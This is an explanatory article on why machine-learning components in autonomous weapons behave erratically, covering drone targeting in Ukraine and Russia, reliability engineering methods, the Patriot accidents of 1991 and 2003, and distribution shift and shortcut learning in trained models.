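# Erratic behaviour of machine learning in autonomous weapons: causes, reliability engineering and accident investigation

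## What is learned in an autonomous weapon, and what "unstable" means

An autonomous weapon is, roughly, a weapon that finds a target and attacks it without a person choosing that target. The idea is older than modern artificial intelligence, and some autonomous weapons contain no AI. In the 2020s, developers began to put machine learning into drones and other military vehicles. In machine learning, engineers write a procedure that fits a rule to examples, instead of writing the rule themselves. The rule might turn a camera image into the label "truck" or into a steering command. The result is usually a neural network, a mathematical function with a great many numbers that the procedure adjusts. Such a function can work well on inputs that resemble the examples and behave erratically on inputs that don't. In a vehicle carrying explosives, erratic behaviour is a safety problem, and weapons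 engineers developed most of their methods for faults of a different kind.

### Who picks the target

States do not agree on exactly what counts as autonomous. *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025) is a draft from the expert group on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). In it, delegations provisionally agreed to cover any weapon, together with the technology built around it, that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator intervening in any of those three tasks. A weapon can still meet this definition if an operator sets the target's parameters beforehand. In remarks transcribed by the United Nations in 2026, the group's chair explained that a system still counts if a person names a class of targets and the system determines which members of the class to attack. The chair told a later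 United Nations meeting that the group had adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026.

In 2025 delegations disputed whether the definition should include "identify" alongside "select and engage", according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*. Reaching Critical Will wrote in its *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* that the chair's team later put the word back. The wording matters because the definition covers only weapons that perform every listed function by themselves.

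The United States has its own definitions in Department of Defense Directive 3000.09. As of March 2026, the directive had last been revised in January 2023 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update within 90 days. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, argues that the new text should treat the chain of software from detection to strike as a weapon system itself. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, published by Just Security in July, complains that people use "semi-autonomous", "operator-supervised" and "autonomous" interchangeably.

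Drones that look alike from the ground can differ in whether they are autonomous weapons. A soldier steers a first-person-view (FPV) drone by live video until impact, so it is a remotely piloted weapon. By late 2025, "last-mile targeting" was fairly standard on Ukrainian FPV drones, according to the Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine*. The pilot clicks on an object on the screen while the video link still works, and the drone tracks that object and flies into it even after jamming has cut the link. The drone steers itself over the last stretch, but it is not an autonomous weapon because the pilot, not the drone, chose the target.

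A common shorthand sorts systems by the operator's role. The human is "in the loop" if the machine cannot attack until an operator approves, "on the loop" if it can attack by itself while an operator watches and may step in, and "out of the loop" if it attacks without human intervention. *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ*, a Ukrainian study of Russian long-range weapons by Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN, also uses these categories.

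A weapon can be autonomous without containing anything learned. The standard example of an autonomous weapon is the Israeli Harpy, which hunts air-defence radars and dates from well before the current wave of AI. It is a loitering munition, an expendable aircraft that circles over an area until it finds something to dive into. *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* (Bode and Watts, 2023) catalogued 24 such munitions and found references to AI in only two, the Russian Lancet-3 and the Turkish Kargu-2. Conversely, an FPV drone with last-mile targeting can carry a neural network while a human chooses the target. The distinction matters because learning may help explain why a weapon behaves erratically, while autonomy affects whether anyone is in a position to stop it.

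### What is in the field in late 2026

Most of the learned software in combat guides a weapon through the last part of its flight. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) reported that neither Russia nor Ukraine was using drones with such software at scale in June 2025. By April 2026, a programmer with Ukraine's National Guard was using the term "task-level autonomy" for automatic tracking, assisted navigation, terminal guidance and visual lock-on, according to Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*. Ukraine's Defence Ministry said in June 2026 that operators fly drones striking up to 200 kilometres behind the front to a designated grid square, where onboard systems take over navigation and targeting, according to Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine uses AI to guide long-range drone strikes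 through electronic warfare*. In late November 2026, Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN described a camera-based navigation module in Russia's Geran-4, Geran-5 and Molniya drones, and guidance systems that keep a drone on a moving target an operator has picked.

Evidence of attacks with no operator in the final phase is more limited, though it has grown during 2026. The best-known case is a Ukrainian test from about mid-2024 that became public only on 10 June 2026. According to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026), ten drones cut their communications link near Chasiv Yar, west of Bakhmut, searched for targets with onboard AI and attacked without human input into the final decision. The journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) adds that the drones were quadcopters, that two Russian soldiers reportedly died, and that the test was a one-off. The only source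 is Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer who is building a 64-drone interceptor battery and wants his country's rules on autonomous targeting loosened. Kyiv has not confirmed his account. What he describes was technically feasible, but a single account from someone with a stake in the issue is weak evidence.

In May 2025 Russian forces were reportedly testing drones that select their own targets and need no operator's approval to strike, launching 30 to 50 a day in groups of two to six, according to the Institute for the Study of War. In October 2025 Ukrainian forces intercepted a V2U, a Russian strike drone that picks its own targets, according to Frontliner's *How Russia’s approach to using AI in the war against Ukraine*. Ukrainian investigators believe that software chose the final target in a Russian drone strike that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026,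 according to Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026).

Some cases are hard to classify. Ukraine officially maintains that it fields no system that selects and engages targets without human involvement, according to an August 2026 summary in Small Wars Journal. Yet in the ministry's June account of its longer-range drones, the software recognises a valid target, marks it and steers the dive, with no mention of an operator's confirmation. Ukrainian soldiers also use the Bumblebee, a drone from Eric Schmidt's company Swift Beat that can work with or without a pilot, according to LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток уже неможливо* (2026), though this capability is little evidence of how often crews use it without one.

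Elsewhere the same functions are in trials. Amir reported in September, in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (2026), that a Swedish drone had picked and struck its own target with the help of a map drawn by a person. Larger uncrewed combat aircraft are in flight testing. The US Collaborative Combat Aircraft programme uses autonomy for sensing and coordination and is meant to leave the decision to use force to a human, according to Small Wars Journal. In *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones* (2026), McAuliffe judged that fully autonomous drones did not yet dominate the battlefield by late September 2026, but thinks it plausible that hundreds or thousands of them will operate at once within a few years.

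### One pass around the loop

Once the operator hands over control, a drone of the Ukrainian longer-range type runs in a closed loop. Each action changes the drone's situation, which changes the next sensor reading, which changes the next action. One pass through the loop takes a fraction of a second.

In the first stage, sensing, the camera turns light into a grid of numbers, and other instruments measure air pressure, rotation and acceleration. This stage doesn't need machine learning, but its hardware limits every later stage. One of the programmers told Euromaidan Press that detection becomes much less reliable when a target covers only a few pixels.

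Recognition comes next, and it relies most on learning. A typical detector takes an image and returns a set of boxes, each with a label ("tank") and a score between 0 and 1. Much Ukrainian vision software builds on free programs such as YOLOv8, according to the Kyiv Independent. Tracking, which means finding the same object again in the next image, may or may not use learning. The simpler kind stores a patch of pixels and searches for a similar patch, much as a camera's autofocus does. A shadow or a line of trees can make this method fail, so the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law sells a module with a neural network that recognises the object itself as it passes through shade.

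The drone also needs to estimate its own position. Jamming often makes satellite navigation useless, so the software compares the roads and rivers below with stored satellite pictures. This matching can be done with or without machine learning. Tomahawk cruise missiles did it with classical code in the 1980s, and the Russian Kh-101 missile does it with an Intel i386 processor, a chip from the same decade, as Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN point out. The drone company Vermeer uses a deep neural network. With either method, a conventional filter usually combines the match with readings from the other instruments, weighting each source by its expected error.

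The weapon then has to decide whether to attack, often by applying a short handwritten rule to a learned score: if the detector's score for "tank" is above some threshold, start the attack. The rule is easy to read, but the learned computation that produces the score is not.

The last step is control, in which a flight controller turns a command such as "go left and down" into motor speeds or the angles of control surfaces. Most flight controllers are classical. They measure the gap between the wanted and the actual attitude and correct in proportion to it, with further terms for how long the gap has lasted and how fast it is changing. A trained model can do this step too. One design that Euromaidan Press describes has separate models for processing the video, finding targets and working out the control signals. A trained function that maps sensor readings or state estimates to actions is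 usually called a *learned policy*.

When a drone banks, its camera swings with it, so the next image depends partly on what the drone has just done. A drone that misreads one image may therefore be looking at the wrong field a minute later, unlike a photo-sorting program, whose mistake on one picture doesn't affect the next. In a test in western Ukraine, light rain blurred the camera of a small strike drone, the D4, and sent it off course for about 20 minutes. Its operators left the controls alone, and it eventually corrected itself and reached the target car, the Kyiv Independent reported.

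The learned parts are a small share of an autonomous weapon. Vermeer's chief executive, Brian Streem, called his company's terrain-matching network one piece among 35 others that have to work, including pressure sensors and flight controllers. So a drone with a neural network can crash for reasons unrelated to the network.

### Where the learned parts come from

Recognition networks nearly always come from *supervised learning*. People label a large set of images, and a program adjusts the network's numbers until its answers match the labels as closely as possible. If *f* is the network, θ its adjustable numbers, and each example *i* pairs an image *x<sub>i</sub>* with a label *y<sub>i</sub>*, training looks for the θ that makes the average error small:

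(1/N) · Σ<sub>i</sub> L( f<sub>θ</sub>(x<sub>i</sub>), y<sub>i</sub> )

Here *N* is the number of examples and *L* is a penalty for a wrong answer. The formula covers only the *N* examples, so the network's behaviour on other images depends on how the fit happens to extend beyond them.

*Imitation learning* trains a program to act in the same way, using recordings of human pilots as examples and what the pilot did with the controls at each moment as the label. In *reinforcement learning*, engineers define a reward instead of supplying examples, such as points for getting closer to a target and a penalty for hitting the ground. The program tries out actions and shifts towards those that earn more reward over a whole flight. This takes a huge number of attempts, and most early ones end in crashes, so developers run them in a simulator. The policy then has to work in real air with real motors,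 and the differences between the simulator and the physical world are called the *simulation-to-reality gap*. Public accounts of Russian and Ukrainian drones mostly cover recognition, tracking and terrain matching, and seldom describe how developers trained the steering.

Most fielded models cannot teach themselves erratic behaviour in the field, because developers freeze them. They train the model in a laboratory or data centre, compress it and load it onto a small processor, often a Raspberry Pi, and from then on its parameters do not change. When Merlin Hipp, the founder of the German company Lancelot Systems, told Euromaidan Press that its model is "learning with every mission flown", he meant the next version, which the company trains on the footage that comes back.

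A frozen network gives the same output for the same input, apart from rounding differences, but it can still behave erratically when its inputs change. If snow falls or the enemy repaints its vehicles, the conditions of use move away from those of training, which is called *distribution shift*. Unless engineers build in a way to flag unfamiliar inputs, the network processes them with the weights it learned in training and returns an output as usual.

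### Three meanings of "unstable"

Engineers use the word "unstable" for at least three different troubles, and discussions of AI weapons tend to run them together.

Training can be unstable. It starts from random numbers and uses the training examples in random order, so running the same procedure twice produces two different networks. In reinforcement learning, one run can produce a network that flies competently and the next a useless one. Developers see this in the laboratory and can keep the better network, but two networks with equal test scores may still behave differently on inputs that the tests left out.

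A control loop can be unstable in a sense that predates machine learning. Suppose a drone is 10 metres to the right of its path, and in each cycle it corrects by some multiple of the error it measures. If it corrects by half the error, the distance shrinks from 10 to 5 to 2.5 metres. If it corrects by twice the error, it ends up 10 metres to the left, then 10 to the right, and keeps swinging indefinitely. If it corrects by two and a half times the error, it ends up 15 metres to the left, then 22.5 to the right, and the error keeps growing. The loop diverges in this last case even though every correction is in the right direction.

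Finally, a tiny change in the input can cause a large change in the output. When a shadow moves across a vehicle, a person would hardly notice the difference in the image, but the detector's score might drop from, say, 0.83 to 0.41. If a decision threshold lies between those two scores, the system can switch from "attack" to "keep looking", or from one target to another.

The discussion below mainly covers control loops that diverge or oscillate and model outputs that jump. Both can occur in flight, after training has ended and the model is frozen. Each can also cause or worsen the other, because a jump in the detector's output suddenly disturbs the control loop, and a swinging airframe exposes the detector to unusual camera angles.

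Recognition errors and guidance errors can be very hard to tell apart from the outside. In a review of reported glitches in the Russian Lancet-3's lock-on mode, the Institute for the Study of War described combat footage published in late January 2024 in which the munition locked onto an armoured vehicle, veered away at the last moment and struck a pile of debris. The institute gave no cause. The recognition software may have switched from the vehicle to the debris, or the guidance may have overcorrected in the last few metres. An ordinary software bug or a sticking control surface could also look much the same on video.

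## How conventional weapons fail, and how their reliability is calculated

A sticking control surface, one possible reason for the Lancet's late swerve, is a hardware fault, the oldest kind of weapon fault. Metal fatigues, seals dry out, and connectors corrode. *Assessing Product Reliability*, a handbook chapter from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes these defects, which appear as a product ages, from "time zero" defects, which are manufacturing mistakes that the final test missed. Either kind can cause a dud, a munition that arrives but doesn't explode.

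Most munitions sit in a depot for years and then have to work once, for a few seconds or minutes. Engineers therefore count some failures per hour and others per shot. The *failure rate* is the expected number of failures per hour, mission or engagement under stated conditions. The conditions matter because a rate measured on shells from a dry depot is a poor guide to shells from a damp one.

### Failure rates and backups

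The failure rate of a large population of one product, plotted against age, often looks like a bathtub seen from the side. Wilkins, a reliability specialist formerly at Hewlett-Packard, describes three stages. The rate falls while the defective units fail, stays low and fairly constant for a long period, and rises once parts wear out. Some manufacturers run new units for a while before delivery so that the weak ones fail in the factory.

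On the flat stretch a single formula covers everything:

R(t) = exp(−λt)

The probability that a unit still works after *t* hours is R(t) = exp(−λt), where λ is the failure rate per hour. The function is exponential because the same proportion of the surviving units fails every hour, as in radioactive decay. NIST's *Exponential* uses a rate of 0.01 per hour and a running time of 100 hours, which gives R = exp(−1), or about 0.37, so about 63 units in 100 have failed. The mean life, 1/λ, is also 100 hours, so most units fail before reaching the mean. For a drone whose electronics fail at a rate of 0.001 per hour, a half-hour flight gives R = exp(−0.0005), or 0.9995, which is one electronics failure in 2,000 flights.

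If the failure rate is constant, a unit that has already run for 500 hours is exactly as likely to survive the next hour as a new one. This assumption is roughly right for failures caused by random shocks but wrong for a worn bearing.

When every part of a weapon has to work, engineers multiply the parts' reliabilities to get the reliability of the whole. Suppose that Vermeer's terrain-matching network and 35 other parts each work 999 times in 1,000. The probability that they all work is 0.999<sup>36</sup>, or about 0.965, so the weapon fails on about one flight in 28. Weapons engineers were doing this kind of calculation by the Second World War. According to a US Department of Defense handbook, the team behind Germany's V-1 flying bomb developed what was probably the first reliability model.

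Backups make a system more reliable because the system fails only when every unit fails, and the units' failure probabilities are multiplied together. For a parallel system, in which one working unit is enough, the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *ETL 1110-2-560* (2001) gives the reliability as 1 − (1 − R<sub>A</sub>)(1 − R<sub>B</sub>), where R<sub>A</sub> and R<sub>B</sub> are the reliabilities of the two units. By this formula, two units that each fail 1 time in 100 fail together 1 time in 10,000. Adding a third identical unit reduces this to 1 time in a million.

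The calculation holds only if the failures are independent. *Product Rule*, a page from the software vendor PTC's manual, points out that if two identical items carry the same load, a load that breaks one will probably break the other. Suppose the two units above share a battery that fails 1 time in 1,000. The pair now fails about 11 times in 10,000 instead of once, and adding more units on the same battery cannot bring the figure below 1 in 1,000. A whole fleet can also share a cause of failure.

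### A fuze, analysed twice

A fuze is the device that sets off a warhead. A simple fuze might have four parts: a battery that activates at launch, a switch that closes on impact, a detonator, and a metal barrier between the detonator and the main charge that slides aside once the weapon is a safe distance away. The fuze can fail to set off the warhead at the target, or it can set it off next to the crew.

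*Failure mode and effects analysis* (FMEA) works upwards from the parts. The engineer lists every part, every way it can fail and what follows.

| Part | How it can fail | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Battery | Gives no current | Dud |
| Impact switch | Stays open on impact | Dud |
| Impact switch | Closed from the start | Detonator fires at launch; the barrier contains it, and the weapon is a dud |
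| Barrier | Never slides aside | Dud |
| Barrier | Aside before launch | Nothing by itself |
| Detonator | Does not fire | Dud |

The engineer then scores each row for severity, likelihood and how hard the fault is to detect beforehand, and changes the design to address the worst faults. But each row covers only one fault, so the table leaves out the worst case here, which is two faults in the same weapon. A switch that is closed from the start ruins only that weapon, and a barrier that is already aside does no harm by itself, but the two faults together kill the crew.

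A *fault tree* catches such combinations because it works downwards from the accident. Stamatelatos and Vesely (2002), in *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications*, set out the method for NASA. The engineer writes the unwanted event at the top, in this case "warhead explodes at launch", and works out what conditions it requires. The barrier must be out of the way too early AND current must reach the detonator too early. The early current can come from a closed switch OR a short circuit in the wiring. Each of these is a basic fault with its own probability, so the branch ends there.

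The engineer then works back up the tree, adding the probabilities under each OR (a good approximation when they are small) and multiplying those under each AND. With invented figures of 1 in 1,000 for the switch, 1 in 1,000 for the short circuit and 1 in 10,000 for the barrier, the result is (0.001 + 0.001) × 0.0001, or one premature explosion in 5 million launches.

The tree also shows that a backup part can make duds less likely but premature explosions more likely. If each of the four parts causes a dud 1 time in 1,000, the fuze fails to explode about 4 times in 1,000. Adding a second impact switch, wired so that either one can fire the detonator, reduces this to about 3 in 1,000. But the second switch might also be closed from the start, which raises the risk of a premature explosion by half, from two in ten million to three. If a single handling fault, such as a drop onto concrete,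 can both knock the barrier aside and jam the switch shut, the two failures are not independent and their probabilities cannot simply be multiplied under the AND. If this happened in one fuze in 100,000, the true risk would be about fifty times the calculated two in ten million.

Both methods depend on parts with known ways of failing, which engineers learn from experience with similar parts, and on a specification that defines failure. NIST leaves that definition to the reliability engineer and the customer. Failure is easy to define for a switch, which should close above a certain shock and stay open below it. Fault-tree analysts also recognise a "command fault", in which a part works correctly but at the wrong time because it received a wrong signal. A technician could take apart a fuze that failed this way and find nothing broken. A computer can send such signals repeatedly without any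 hardware fault.

### Dhahran, 1991

Software doesn't wear out. Its faults are present in every copy from the first day and cause failures only under certain conditions. A backup computer running the same program will therefore fail in the same way at the same moment.

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, a Patriot air-defence battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia failed to engage an Iraqi Scud missile, which hit a barracks and killed 28 American soldiers. The standard account is *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), by the US General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency. The Army had acquired the Patriot to defend Europe against Soviet aircraft flying at up to about twice the speed of sound, and expected crews to move it often and run it for a few hours at a time. In the Gulf, crews kept it in fixed positions and ran it for days against missiles flying at about five times the speed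 of sound.

When the Patriot's radar picked up something that looked like a Scud, the computer calculated where the object should be a moment later and examined only that patch of sky, called the range gate. If the object appeared there, the system confirmed it as a Scud. To place the gate, the computer needed the missile's speed and the time. Its clock counted tenths of a second in whole numbers, and the program multiplied the count by 0.1 to get seconds. In binary, 0.1 runs on forever, as one third does in decimal, but the computer's registers held only 24 bits. Cutting off the rest made each tenth of a second about 0.000000095 seconds too short, according to the University of Toronto's *Two disasters caused by computer arithmetic errors*.

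The battery had been on for about 100 hours, or 3,600,000 tenths of a second, over which the error adds up to 0.34 seconds. GAO put the resulting shift of the range gate at 687 metres, which implies a missile moving at about 2,000 metres per second. At the 3,750 miles per hour that GAO gives elsewhere for a Scud, the shift would be nearer 575 metres. In either case the radar was searching the wrong part of the sky, and the battery never fired.

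The computer scientist Robert Skeel noticed a puzzle in this explanation at the time. Tracking depends on the time between two radar pulses, so if the clock ran slow by one part in a million for both, the difference between them would also be off by only one part in a million, which is negligible. Skeel's *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile* explains that programmers adapting the software for fast missiles had written a more accurate time conversion, but had not inserted it in all of the half a dozen or so places that needed it. The computer therefore subtracted a slightly wrong time from a nearly right one, and the previously harmless inaccuracy became dangerous because the errors no longer cancelled.

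R(t) is no use for a fault like this. According to GAO, the fault made the Patriot less accurate until, after about 20 hours of continuous running, the range gate had shifted by half and the system could no longer track a Scud. Rebooting the computer took 60 to 90 seconds and reset the clock to zero.

The Army knew much of this. On 11 February it received Israeli data showing a 20 per cent shift after eight hours, and it released corrected software on 16 February. But officials never used the data to work out when the system would become useless, because they assumed that nobody ran a battery for that long. On 21 February they warned crews about "very long run times" without saying how many hours that meant. The new software reached Dhahran on 26 February, a day after the attack. The data existed only because Israeli commanders had connected external recorders to their Patriots. American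 commanders had refused to do so because they feared the recorders might shut the system down.

### Allied aircraft, 2003

Patriots shot down two allied aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. A Patriot can run in semi-automatic mode, where an operator must approve each launch, or in automatic mode, where it fires unless an operator stops it.

On the night of 22 March, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The battery's crew fired, killing both airmen. The UK Ministry of Defence's inquiry summary, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), lists eight groups of contributory factors. The computer's criteria for anti-radiation missiles were based on types from all over the world and were so broad that a descending Tornado met them. The aircraft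 should have answered the battery's identification-friend-or-foe (IFF) signal, a coded radio query, but its IFF equipment had a fault, probably in the power supply, that gave the aircrew no warning. A simpler IFF code might have worked, but the battery did not have the codes. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew knew little about the surrounding air traffic. They had about a minute to decide, and the Army had trained them to react quickly and trust the system. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

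*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reported that US Central Command found the crew had acted within existing procedures, and that its officials blamed the failed IFF equipment for the misidentification. The British inquiry is more convincing, because a failed transponder alone would not have made an aeroplane look like a missile.

On 2 April a Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala and killed its pilot, Nathan White. According to Central Command's summary, as described in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), one battery reported the jet as a missile, the command centre also mistook it for one, and a second battery then detected it and concluded that it was the target. Each report made the other units more confident, and the centre ordered a launch.

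Hawley (2017) gives a different account in *Patriot Wars*, drawing on more than 35 years as an engineering psychologist working on Army air defence, including the Army's human-factors review after these shootdowns. In his account, electromagnetic interference had produced a false missile track, and the operators had not mistaken the jet for a missile. After the Tornado shootdown, commanders had told batteries to keep their launchers on standby while leaving the system in automatic mode. The officer in charge at the command centre, intending only to prepare, ordered "Bring your launchers to ready". Because the system was in automatic mode, this amounted to an order to fire. The interceptor flew to where the missile should have been, switched on its own seeker and found the F/A-18.

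The accounts disagree about what the officer intended, and the Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, warned that the data were often too limited to establish exact causes. If Hawley is right about the interference, the agreement between the batteries was weak evidence of a missile. Patriot radars working near each other and following the same aircraft could together create such ghost tracks, so a second battery's report did not independently confirm the first. The operators, under pressure and without using a formula, treated the reports as independent, the same mistake an engineer makes by multiplying the failure rates of two units that share a power source.

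The Defense Science Board also noted that coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties in the 30 days of the campaign, while Patriots engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles. If the system mistook a friendly aircraft for a missile on only one sortie in 10,000, it would still report about four false missiles alongside the nine real ones, and a crew trained to trust the screen would be wrong nearly a third of the time. The designers had a mass missile attack in mind, and a largely automatic protocol made sense for that. Hawley traces the logic of the automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there were no friendly aircraft.

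### Why such accidents happen

Hawley calls the 2003 shootdowns "normal accidents", a term from the sociologist Charles Perrow. In Perrow's theory, small faults will eventually combine into a disaster in any system that is both complex, meaning its parts interact in more ways than anyone can foresee, and tightly coupled, meaning one event triggers the next before people can step in. Better management can only partly solve the problem, because tight coupling requires central control while complexity requires decisions by the people on the spot.

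Researchers on "high-reliability organisations" are more hopeful. They study aircraft carriers, nuclear submarines and air traffic control, where crews run dangerous technology for years with few accidents. They credit habits such as constant wariness and deference to whoever knows most. Hawley also accepts this view, but says Army Patriot units were not high-reliability organisations. After 1991 the Army cut crews' training and experience and drilled them in fixed procedures. It changed the training after 2003, but when Hawley wrote in 2017, tests that departed from the script still produced similar incidents.

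Jeffrey Ding's *Machine Failing* argues that both schools begin their analysis too late. Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, looks at the years before a system reaches its users. American military software has usually followed a "waterfall" model, in which officials set the requirements, a contractor designs and builds to them, and operators try the product near the end. By then, Ding argues, confusing displays are already built in, nobody has found the hazards that a user would have spotted, and the known hazards cost too much to fix.

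Ding's evidence is strongest where people had identified the problem before the accident. Training exercises had revealed the Patriot's poor IFF performance, and the Defense Science Board was "puzzled" that nobody had fixed it. Operational tests had shown that the system could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles. Ding finds the same pattern in the case of the cruiser USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing 290 people. The crew believed that the airliner was descending when it was climbing. Years earlier, Matt Jaffe, an engineer on the ship's Aegis combat system, had pushed unsuccessfully for a display showing how fast an aircraft's altitude was changing, so operators had to work it out in their heads. None of these problems was an unforeseeable interaction, though Ding concedes that the ghost tracks behind the F/A-18 shootdown fit Perrow's theory better.

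He is less persuasive on Dhahran. He is right that the accident was not "normal", since engineers understood the cause and had a patch, but wrong that a better organisational culture in the Army could not have prevented it. A message telling crews to restart the computer every eight hours would have been enough, and sending it depended on organisation, not software design. The Patriot's software was not frozen at the time either, as the project office modified it six times during the conflict, partly in response to reports from users. Quick revision needs thorough testing as much as waterfall development does, since, if Skeel is correct, an incomplete modification stopped the errors from cancelling.

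Ding's one favourable case is Kessel Run, a US Air Force software unit that builds its tools in short cycles with their users. When its flight-planning program faltered during the evacuation of Kabul in 2021, the team worked out fixes with the operators within 12 hours. That is a good record, but it covers 17 days of using software that schedules aircraft. According to Ding, a mishap might have sent a plane off without a tanker to refuel it and forced it to land in a country that would not take the passengers.

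## Why a learned policy goes wrong in conditions it was not trained on

An engineer could find the Patriot's clock error by reading the lines of code that caused it. A learned policy can fly a drone into a hillside even when its code has no errors, no part has broken and its training went to plan, because training only has to produce good results on the training examples.

### What training leaves open

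Engineers treat the training examples as random draws from a distribution, *P*, which sets how often each kind of situation turns up. In those terms, training approximately minimises the expected loss under *P*:

E<sub>(x, y) ~ P</sub> [ L( f<sub>θ</sub>(x), y ) ]

A weapon in use meets inputs from a distribution *Q* that differs from the training distribution *P*, and its performance depends on its average error over *Q*. Inputs that are common in *Q* but absent from *P* do not contribute to the training loss, so the network's output for them is a by-product of fitting other inputs. Inputs that are rare in *P* contribute very little. If one training image in 1,000 shows snow, a detector that gets every snowy image wrong loses only a tenth of a percentage point of accuracy on the training data.

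A small example shows how much room this leaves. Suppose engineers want a rule that steers a drone back to its path, and they have four recordings of a pilot. At 0, 1, 2 and 3 metres from the path, the pilot turned back towards it by 0, 2, 4 and 6 degrees. Two formulas for the turn at distance *d* fit these recordings perfectly:

A(d) = 2d

B(d) = 2d − 0.05 · d(d − 1)(d − 2)(d − 3)

At each recorded distance one of the factors in B is zero, so B gives the same answer as A. Between 0 and 3 metres the two differ by at most 0.05 degrees, which no pilot would notice. At 5 metres, A turns the drone 10 degrees back towards its path and B only 4. At 6 metres, A turns it back 12 degrees, while B turns it 6 degrees away from the path. A strong gust could push the drone that far and reveal the difference. The recordings give no reason to prefer A to B, and more recordings from the same 3 metres would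 hardly help.

Neural networks tend to learn simple patterns before complicated ones, which is part of the reason they often work on inputs outside their training examples. But the simplest pattern in the data is not always the one the engineers intended them to learn.

### Four ways in which conditions change

*Anomaly-Informed Confidence Calibration for Vision-Based Safety Prediction* (Mao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) includes two functions in its notation for a vehicle's closed loop. One turns the state of the world into a camera image, and the other turns the current state and the vehicle's action into the next state. A policy is trained as if both functions were fixed, but either can change afterwards.

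Snow, smoke and a new camera change the image without changing the target or the drone. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a targeting model that was trained in forests and misidentifies vehicles in a desert. Even a different viewing angle can cause errors. *An Empirical Study on What Matters for Viewpoint-Generalizable Policies* (Nakura, Krishna and colleagues, 2026) describes current robot policies as brittle when the camera moves. *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (Shaya, 2026) measured the loss of accuracy in networks that distinguish 40 types of civilian vehicle in radar images. Networks trained at a single downward angle scored between 83 and 89 per cent at that angle. Across all the training mixes Shaya tried, accuracy averaged 57 per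 cent when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, 39 per cent at 30 degrees and 26 per cent at 45.

A heavier payload, a chipped propeller or a strong wind changes a drone's dynamics, so the same command produces a different movement. Ferede, Blaha and colleagues (*One Net to Rule Them All*, 2025) trained steering policies for a 3-inch and a 5-inch racing quadcopter. In simulation, policies fitted to one drone crashed in at least 99.8 per cent of runs on the other. A change in dynamics usually changes the images the policy receives too. When Mao and colleagues disturbed the steering of a model car, the car soon drifted to places from which the training data contained no images.

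The correct label for an image can change even when every pixel stays the same. A pickup truck that carried soldiers in March may carry refugees in April, but a detector that learned in March to label pickups as military will give it the same label with the same score. Researchers call this concept shift. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), a survey, also uses the term for kinds of objects that were absent from the training data. According to *FindMeIfYouCan* (2025), a detector may either give such an object a label it knows, with a score above the threshold, or fail to detect it. For example, it might label an unfamiliar model of ambulance as an armoured vehicle or miss it and treat the road as empty.

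Lastly, the mix of cases can change. Suppose a detector recognises 90 per cent of tanks and mistakes 1 per cent of other vehicles for tanks. Where half the vehicles are tanks, about 99 per cent of its "tank" labels are right. On a road where one vehicle in 100 is a tank, only 48 per cent are right (0.009 out of 0.0189). The Patriot crews faced the same problem in 2003, when friendly aircraft vastly outnumbered missiles. *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents* (2026) notes, in its review of earlier work, that a model's stated confidence no longer matches how often it is right once the proportions change. Engineers can correct for this if they know the new proportions, but in a war they seldom do.

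### Accidental cues

If every tank in a training set stands on mud and every lorry on asphalt, a network can classify them all correctly by learning to recognise mud. Researchers call such a cue a shortcut, and this one fails when a tank is on a road.

Shaya looked for shortcuts in MSTAR, a public set of radar images of ten military vehicles that researchers have used as a benchmark for more than 25 years. Shaya blanked out the middle of every image, removing the vehicle and leaving only a 16-pixel-wide frame of ground. A network trained and tested on these frames identified the missing vehicle 73.3 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. The ground alone is therefore enough for a good score, though this does not prove that a network given the whole image relies on it.

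Shaya's other test, which used a newer set of images of civilian vehicles called ATRNet-STAR, comes closer to proving it. Shaya trained a network on images from two plain scenes, sandstone and bare soil, and tested it on images from a factory, a city and woodland. Accuracy was 96.8 per cent on fresh images of the old scenes and 22.8 per cent on the new ones. When Shaya retrained the network on only a square around each vehicle, accuracy in the new scenes rose to 30.8 per cent, so the background had been lowering accuracy. But hiding it recovered only 8 of the 74 lost points. The square still contained some ground, and the rest of the loss may lie in how the vehicles themselves appear to the radar. A large model pretrained on about 180,000 radar images did no better in the new scenes. With the vehicles hidden in images of familiar scenes, it scored 4 to 6 points higher than the ordinary network,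 which suggests it had learned more about terrain.

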